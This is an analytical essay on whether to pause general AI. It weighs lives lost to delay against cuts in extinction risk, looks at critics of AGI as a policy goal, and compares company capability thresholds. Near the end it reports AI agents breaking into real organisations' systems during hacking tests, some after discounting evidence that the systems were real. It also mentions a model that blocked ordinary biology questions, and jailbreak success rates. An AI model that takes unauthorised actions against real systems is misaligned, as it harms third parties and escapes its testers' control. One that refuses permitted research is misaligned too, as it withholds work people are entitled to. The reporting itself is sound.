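Past pauses have sometimes ended quickly and sometimes become permanent. Biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) in 1974, and soon resumed them under safety rules. Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and eventually abandoned nuclear power. The biologists could restart once they agreed on how to contain their experiments. PauseAI proposes an AI pause that would end only when developers could guarantee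 safety, which might never happen. A short waiting period like Amodei's is much less likely to become permanent.

Opponents of a ban have to choose how far to press the argument that it could stop superintelligence for ever, since this conflicts with their warning that other countries would cheat. If cheating were easy, the ban wouldn't stop it for ever. Bostrom recognises that tight worldwide enforcement makes a permanent ban more likely, while loose enforcement leaves development to the least cooperative states.

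### The reply that tools are enough

Aguirre argues in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. He says they have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that some of the most capable systems, such as those for scientific prediction, are narrow. Physics and medicine already have human researchers, so he would give them powerful tools, including some general-purpose ones, instead of building "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses".

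He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks new treatments would be little use if AI led to a world war or the collapse of society. His claim that almost everyone would still enjoy AGI's benefits after a wait holds only if the wait is short. At today's death rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in 20 years, which is 15% of the number now alive.

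Emma Pierson, an AI professor, carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother had breast cancer at 45, and surgeons recently removed Pierson's ovaries. In a June 2026 Atlantic essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she explained why she still hopes that more powerful AI will be delayed. Dario Amodei, who mentored her when she was a student, predicted in 2024 that superhuman AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%.

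Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon enough for her to bet her life on it. AI does best where it can generate unlimited data, experiment freely and see exactly what happened, as in chess, mathematics and programming. Cancer data are limited, clinical trials take years, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. The physician Emilia Javorsky takes a similar view in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), and argues that companies are using a false promise of a cure to justify a dangerous race.

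These obstacles weaken the case for general AI without strengthening the case for narrow AI, because a narrow tool that designs drugs has to wait for the same clinical trials as a superintelligence would. If trials and data hold medicine back more than a lack of intelligence does, AI of either kind will save fewer lives in the next few years, and a pause will do less harm. It would still do some harm, because if cures arrived ten years after superintelligence, launching it a year later would delay them by a year.

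Pierson also argues that researchers underuse the AI they have, including general-purpose chatbots. Her students used to write code to analyse medical data and now describe what they want in plain English. She would welcome more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only effect, but she worries that its effects are much broader and that institutions aren't ready for them. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it feared that people might use the model to make biological weapons, so at first it blocked answers to most basic questions about biology. This made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A narrow tool for reading scans doesn't have this problem, because its abilities are of no use to a terrorist.

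Bostrom agrees that better medicine would change how long we should wait for superintelligence. He says that if people became confident that a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people alive today would live to see superintelligence arrive. He adds that the treatment could come from specialised AI. Even someone who accepts his whole approach would therefore have a reason to wait longer if narrow AI succeeded. But he thinks such a treatment is unlikely to arrive soon, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach most of the world.

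### Proteins, mammograms, prime numbers and diagnoses

AlphaFold's protein predictions won its creators a Nobel Prize, and it is the favourite example of people who think narrow AI is enough. But as Pierson points out, it hasn't yet revolutionised drug development. A protein's shape can help a chemist find a molecule that sticks to it, but the chemist still has to work out whether blocking that protein would help patients, and whether the molecule is safe. A narrow system can therefore solve a famous scientific problem, but this may do little for patients until someone solves the remaining problems. Supporters of general AI could reasonably say they want a system that can work on every step.

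The evidence from breast screening is closer to patients, because it comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported that radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. AI had also cut the work of reading scans by 44% in interim results, according to ecancer, a news site for cancer specialists.

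The trial doesn't show how many lives the tool saved. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Even so, the tool provides a medical benefit without a language model.

The most impressive example for general AI comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first but said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

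Neither people nor narrow programs had managed this in 167 years, which is strong evidence that general AI can make discoveries that narrow AI has not. It's weaker evidence about medicine, because mathematics is the kind of subject where Pierson expects AI to do well. A computer can check a proof within days, but testing a cancer drug takes years and many patients. A pause that began in 2023 might well have prevented the proof, but one that began now would still let people use existing models.

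Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is harder to classify because it does a narrow job with general-purpose models. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI described a study in which the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before diagnosing them. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians who could consult reference materials were right 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

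Simulated patients are easier to deal with than real ones, and few generalists would expect to solve the hardest published cases without a specialist. But the lead on ordinary emergencies is also large, and it comes from models that weren't built only for medicine. If a ban stopped companies from using general models, patients would lose tools like MAI-DxO. If the ban only stopped the training of more capable models, hospitals could keep using MAI-DxO, but Microsoft could no longer improve it by switching to a better model.

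None of these studies answers the question directly, because none gives a specialised model and a general one the same task. The Swedish trial compared AI-assisted radiologists with other radiologists, and Microsoft compared its system with physicians. ASCO AI in Oncology's *From Task-Specific Tools to Generalist Models* (2026) reports on a review in *Cell Reports Medicine* that proposes using generalist models to combine cancer patients' scans, tissue samples, genetic data and clinical records. In principle, such a model could notice patterns that a tool for reading scans would miss. But the article doesn't report a comparison of the two kinds of model, and the review cautions that a model that processes more data won't necessarily give doctors more useful answers. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same patients' records and compare the patients' outcomes.

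### What a two-year pause might cost

A calculation shows how much depends on the share of the benefits that narrow AI could provide. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 million people die each year, that AI could prevent 10% of those deaths, that narrow AI alone could prevent half of that 10%, and that a pause lasts two years.

- Pausing all AI would cost 60 million × 2 × 10% = 12 million lives.
- Pausing only general AI would cost half as many, or 6 million.

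Six million is about 0.07% of the 8.2 billion people alive today. Pausing general AI would therefore prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average, if it reduced the risk of human extinction by about 0.07 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.93%. Carlsmith's threshold of 0.1 to 1 percentage points for each year of delay is higher mainly because he assumes that safe superintelligence would prevent every death.

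| Change to the assumptions | Lives lost by pausing general AI | Cut in extinction risk that would offset them |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| The pause lasts ten years | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| AI could prevent 1% of deaths | 0.6 million | 0.007 points |
| AI could prevent 50% of deaths | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| Narrow AI provides 90% of the benefit | 1.2 million | 0.015 points |
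| Narrow AI provides 10% of the benefit | 10.8 million | 0.13 points |
| Ten years, 50% of deaths, and narrow AI provides 10% | 270 million | 3.3 points |

Whether a pause could achieve such a cut depends mostly on the size of the starting risk. Suppose that safety researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in one of Bostrom's cases, and could not do so without the pause. A two-year pause would then remove 19% of the starting risk and, under the original assumptions, break even at a starting risk of about 0.4%. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, a ten-year pause would remove about 65% of the risk and break even at about 5%. Disagreements about AlphaFold often come from different estimates of the starting risk. Someone who puts the risk from AGI at 10% or more should favour the pause in both cases, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose it in both.

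The calculation assumes AI could achieve the 10% immediately, but AI would take years to reach its full effect. A two-year delay pushes back the whole process, so the total loss depends on the share of deaths that AI could eventually prevent. If general AI would one day prevent most deaths, the 50% row is closer to the truth than the first row, even if the first cures are a decade away. This is the best reason to think the original figure is too low. But if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, they might make up some of the lost time.

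Other omissions have the opposite effect. A pause would give up only the benefits that neither narrow AI nor *existing* general models could provide. If hospitals could go on using systems like MAI-DxO, that share would be less than the 50% assumed here. The calculation also counts every death equally, although ordinary medicine might give an elderly patient another ten years, while extinction would take about 40 from the average person. Counting years of life instead would reduce the required cut in risk to about 0.02 points. That adjustment disappears if superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years, because a patient who died during the pause would lose nearly as many years as someone who died in a catastrophe.

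A pause might also fail to reduce the risk at all, for example if a secret project caught up while careful companies waited. In that case, the deaths caused by delaying AI's benefits would not be offset by any reduction in risk.

The largest omission is people who haven't been born yet. If their lives count, extinction would be far worse than 8.2 billion deaths, and a tiny reduction in its probability could justify a long delay. Bostrom made this argument himself in 2003, and in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he appears to have replied that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes how much this matters for AI. If AI systems replaced humanity, they might spread through the universe, so the catastrophe would be terrible for the people alive at the time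 but need not leave the future empty. That would be a consolation only if the lives of those AI systems had value, which nobody knows how to quantify.

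## The case that AGI is the wrong subject for policy

Another group of critics objects to treating AGI as an event that governments could hasten or delay, as most arguments for and against a pause do. They think AGI is too vague to be a milestone, and that arguing about it leaves governments less able to deal with the AI that people already use. They disagree about how powerful AI will become, and not all of them oppose slowing it down.

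### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who compared AI to vehicles, set out the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies and that its effects will take decades to spread. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

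"AI as Normal Technology" divides progress in AI into three parts. Methods are new techniques, such as large language models. Applications are the products that developers build with them. Adoption happens when people and organisations use those products and change how they work. Methods can improve very quickly, but applications often take much longer when mistakes have serious consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through a feedback loop, in which better software lets them drive in more places and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because the cars had to be safe at each stage.

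Adoption can be slower still. Factory owners were slow to gain from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings, retrain workers and reorganise production. Generative AI looks like an exception, because 40% of American adults took it up within two years of the first mass-market product, while 20% took up personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that these figures ignore how much people use each technology.

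For the same reason, they distrust exam results. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, which is hard to score because lawyers can reasonably disagree about the best strategy.

### Why AGI might mark no threshold

The two men apply this argument to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable arrival nor immediate effects.

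Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three groups and find a problem with each. Some are based on a system's effects, such as outperforming people at most paid work, but those effects depend on what people let the system do. An AI can't replace a medical researcher, for example, if nobody allows it to run large experiments on patients. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which is hard to observe from outside. The most common kind uses test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give a government nothing to act on.

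This is a good argument against a law that takes effect when AGI arrives, but few of the main pause proposals work that way. A developer can find out whether a training run will exceed 10²⁴ FLOP without settling what AGI means. The Statement on Superintelligence is the main proposal that does depend on a definition of this kind. The lack of a clear threshold also doesn't show that there is no danger. Speed limits save lives even though driving doesn't become dangerous at one exact speed.

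Narayanan and Kapoor base a separate argument about danger on the difference between capability and power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it gets, and power is its ability to change the world around it. They complain that Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two, because it includes both proving theorems and ordering materials. Developers can make a system better at proofs, but people still decide whether to give it a budget. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under supervision because badly controlled systems make too many errors to be profitable. Among self-driving companies, for instance, the cautious Waymo did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

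They admit that this didn't work for social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a product. Competition could also weaken human oversight, since Gwern's argument about tools and agents implies that owners of fast, reliable AI will lose money if they wait for a person to approve its decisions.

### Resilience instead of a pause

If most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use, a halt to training targets the wrong stage. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, so that attacks and accidents do less damage whichever system causes them. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing emails whether a person or an AI wrote them. To make biological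 attacks harder, Narayanan and Kapoor favor checking orders for synthetic biology materials. They also support transparency rules for developers, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

They oppose nonproliferation, which means restricting who can develop or obtain powerful models so that few people have dangerous capabilities. They fear it would concentrate power and take useful tools away from defenders. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), they estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the frontier. Restrictions would therefore delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months, unless governments also controlled open-weight models and decided which research people could publish.

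They don't reject precaution altogether, but they ask for stronger justification when a measure targets harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A president who stopped frontier training by emergency order would need to meet the highest standard. A pause that Congress passed after debate would avoid the last objection but not the other two.

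The essay also concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore protects jobs better than it protects against weapons, and the case against restrictions depends on whether defenders can keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders could, but say that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work this requires. If so, a few extra months might be valuable, and they accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

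Slow adoption also weakens one argument against a pause. If hospitals need decades to make good use of AI, they would lose less from a two-year delay in new models, because they would still be learning to use the existing ones.

They also oppose drastic measures because they consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its users' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. The comparison supports inaction less than they suggest, because a 2% chance of disaster was a good reason to take the asteroid seriously while astronomers kept measuring. Their better point is that astronomers had a reliable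 way to calculate the 2%, whereas estimates of AI risk are personal judgements that vary by orders of magnitude.

### AGI as a goal for researchers

Sixteen researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits made a related argument to their own profession. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

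- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and wrongly assume they want the same thing.
- **Bad science:** researchers can interpret almost any result as progress towards a vague goal.
- **Presumed neutrality:** a definition of intelligence looks technical but contains choices about which abilities matter.
- **Goal lottery:** money or luck decides which goals researchers adopt, as when the industry bet on rule-based "expert systems" and neglected neural networks for decades.
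- **Generality debt:** developers promise a system that can do anything and put off deciding what it is for.
- **Exclusion:** a few companies with enough computing power set the goals, with little input from other disciplines or the people affected.

Eryk Salvaggio, one of the sixteen, applied the traps to politicians in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025). He traced how the definition of AGI changed during a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They first described AGI as a system that could do anything a person can do at a computer, but better. After several changes, they described it as systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that this last definition could describe a calculator.

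Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the term "AGI" has attracted too much hype to be useful, though they accept that a better definition might avoid some of the traps. They also prefer many specific goals to one big one, and want researchers to divide computing power more evenly among those goals.

This wouldn't require a pause, because it concerns what researchers aim for and wouldn't forbid any kind of system. But if governments followed Salvaggio's advice to reward tools for specific problems, they would encourage much of what Aguirre wants without having to agree that AGI is dangerous. The argument's weakness is that a general system can sometimes be the quickest way to reach a specific goal. For example, proving the Riemann hypothesis was a very specific goal, and a general-purpose model did it.

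### Who gains from talk of AGI

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, asks who benefits when people expect AGI. In 2025 it called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because supporters can use it to justify almost any expense or harm. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismissed concerns about AI's energy use, saying that people weren't organised to solve climate change. AI Now takes his reasoning to be that AGI has the best chance of solving it. According to AI Now, such promises keep investors paying for data centres and give governments an excuse not to deal with the AI already in use.

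It compares this to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme relied on more computing power and data, and failed to meet its aims.

AI Now thinks warnings about extinction have much the same effect as the promises: they make AI products look immensely powerful, encourage a race with China and reduce the debate to whether to speed up or slow down. On this view, campaigners who want to pause AGI help promote the companies they hope to stop. AI Now is more interested in who decides how AI is used. It wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI, and it treats parents who fight facial recognition in classrooms as experts on the issue. Halting frontier training would not settle either of these disputes.

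But a claim can be both useful to companies and true. Some investors don't regard safety campaigns as free advertising, since they paid for a campaign against New York's RAISE bill. AI Now's technical case also looks weak now. It cited scholars who argue that AI can't create anything and only remixes what people have made, which is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI Now's concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on that case and becomes more serious if AGI is possible, because the companies that owned it would be even more powerful.

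### Harm from the attempt

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, thinks AI companies are chasing something they can't build, and that governments should intervene anyway. He wrote in September that nobody knows how to create superintelligence or whether it is possible (Newport, 2026, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*). He expects it to need many more breakthroughs, and he dismisses the idea that AI will make them by improving itself, which he considers a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

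He believes the attempt is dangerous because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. His main example is the summer's hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, OpenAI gave AI agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them in a badly isolated environment because it wanted to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

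Newport's reasons for doubting superintelligence are weak. An idea can be sixty years old and still come true, and he doesn't say which breakthroughs are missing. His argument about harm would hold even if he were wrong about superintelligence. That argument is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect risks to come mainly from deployment, because this damage happened while a developer was testing its system. Stronger defences at Hugging Face might have helped, but so might rules about how companies run such tests.

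Newport comes closest of these critics to supporting a pause on general AI. He points out that AI includes systems that play games, study proteins or drive cars, which have little to do with language models. Slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore leave most kinds of AI research unaffected. He doesn't name a law, and he would be content for the companies to continue if they followed ordinary safety procedures and focused on useful products.

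### What progress in 2026 has changed

Sceptics who relied on the survey of AI researchers that Brookings cited in 2025 now need newer evidence, because AI agents have become much better at freelance work since then. The researchers may still have been right that scaling alone wouldn't produce AGI, because developers have also changed their methods, for instance by training models through trial and error to use tools. But that wouldn't support the claim that AGI was far away, which some sceptics used the survey to defend.

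Rapid technical progress is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2025 that their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. A proof of a famous conjecture is progress in methods and is little evidence about adoption. The economic evidence so far supports them. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about risk, accepts that American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment has risen even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate.

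Thompson thinks the comparison with earlier technologies also fails because cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the same point, predicting that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and that the resulting systems will be able to do the things Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible.

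Narayanan and Kapoor have moved partly towards their opponents. In April 2025 they thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than AI was to suddenly begin improving itself. A month later they wrote that they could be wrong, and recommended early-warning systems. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement broke the pattern, though he wasn't very worried about this. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, as they wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They announced STABL, a nonprofit that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They still think slow-moving institutions will limit AI's effects, and they still criticise people who rely mainly on slowing its capabilities.

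Their evidence that self-improvement hasn't arrived comes from asking AI agents to do open-ended research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Open-ended research is a better test than an exam because it has no answer key, but the result may not last. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

It's hard to say what else would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called their worldview "almost tautological" and warned readers not to adopt it just because a single model had disappointed them. Since no new model can confirm or refute this view, it has to be tested some other way. They have offered a few tests. For example, they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, and they say that rapid adoption in high-stakes work would count against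 their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an AI could start improving itself without meeting any definition of AGI, or meet one without being close to improving itself. This concession matters more for a pause than their doubts about AGI do. Rules such as Amodei's speed limit and California's SB 27 are consistent with it, because they restrict the use of AI for AI research and don't mention AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor might still object that these rules are precautionary, but not that they target an imaginary milestone.

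### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many of these critics also believe that fear of future AI distracts from the harm AI does now. In September, Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the public and political debate, as had happened about once a year since the 2023 pause letter.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

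Each participant either saw no headlines or read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about threats to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

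The table shows how ratings differed between people who read the existential headlines and people who read none. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
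|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
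| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Most ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from it. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and wasn't reproduced in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they read.

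This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe in the text as no consistent evidence of distraction. The experiments measured opinions soon after people read five headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of coverage.

More importantly, the critics mostly worry that existential warnings will take up limited legislative hearings, foundation money and news coverage. A person can worry about extinction and bias at the same time, but a committee, foundation or newspaper that gives more to one has less left for the other. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study legislators, funders or editors, so existential warnings could still crowd out other subjects there even if the public's concerns stayed the same.

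Some evidence suggests that warnings about extinction have not come to dominate public debate or lawmaking. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction had not mobilised the public for long, and that people became more concerned when they heard about nearer harms such as lost jobs. American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024, the year after the pause letter, and most state AI laws deal with present harms. But legislators might have passed more of these laws if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out, researchers would have to track hearings, grants and news coverage before and after events like the 2023 letter.

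## The case for judging systems by what harm they can do

A rule about AI can apply to any system with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, regardless of how broad the system is or whether it counts as AGI. Supporters of this approach point out that a general-purpose model can become dangerous long before anyone agrees that it is AGI. They add that some narrow systems are also dangerous, and a pause on general AI would not cover them.

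Events in September 2026 supported the first point. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could decide that the model required stronger safeguards without settling whether it was AGI, which people soon began arguing about.

Sarma and colleagues give governments similar advice, even though their subject is forecasting AGI. They would base safety measures on what AI systems can do and on whether a new ability changes an existing risk, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. They also suggest events that should make planners think again, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Amodei adds that the danger also depends on developers' choices, so a model can be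 more dangerous than an equally capable one if its developer didn't test its safeguards properly.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of some dangerous ability at which a developer must have extra safeguards in place. Setting one requires describing the ability, a way to test for it, and the safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published policies with such thresholds. The policies were voluntary, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

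The three best-known policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The table gives one example from each.

| Company | Named ability | Test | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Benchmarks and assessments by experts | Protection during development as well as before release |
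| Anthropic | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | No test fixed in advance | Filters on the model's answers, controls on who is exempt from them, and security against theft |
| Google | Helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | "Early warning" tests, which raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold | Security for the weights, limits on use, and a reasoned case that the remaining risk is acceptable |

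OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability. The harm must be one that people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three abilities met these conditions in 2025: hacking, speeding up AI research, and helping with biological and chemical weapons.

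Each ability has two levels. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, so the safeguards have to start during development.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. It scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so the company built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

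OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model, so OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts. At first, the company offered the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's general release on 3 September, two days after the company confirmed the Critical rating.

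None of these steps depended on how many other things Astra could do. However, all three policies are rules that a company applies to its own frontier models, so they don't cover a university laboratory that builds a narrow model for designing proteins. The policies also leave out some serious harms. Discrimination is much older than frontier AI, and job losses build up over years, so neither would meet OpenAI's conditions, however many people they affected.

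### Who decides that a model is dangerous

The companies choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical level requires either an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires either AI to replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly as a result of automation.

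Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a developer would have to achieve in a single year to double the rate.

Anthropic counts expected doublings as well as observed ones, so the decision rests partly on a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how this worked in November. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said the model probably hadn't met the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that the threshold had been met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because one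 is about a single model and the other is about the company's research, but a law would have to specify which of them counts.

Companies can also change what happens at a threshold. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

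Google applies similar reasoning to releases. It may judge that a model adds little risk if other companies already offer equally capable models with few safeguards. This is sensible for one company, but if every company does it, the weakest safeguards become the standard. Competition doesn't always lead to a release, though. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was keeping its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now.

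OpenAI's 2025 policy called for halting further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer, but it continued smaller work under stricter controls. It was also rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI may have judged Astra correctly, but outsiders cannot check much of that judgment. A legal threshold would work better if someone other than the developer chose the tests, as the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could.

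### Break-ins during testing

Testing for a dangerous ability can also do damage. In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic reported four such incidents between July and September. The testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

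Meta confirmed a similar break-in, which CNN reported in August. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during ten test runs.

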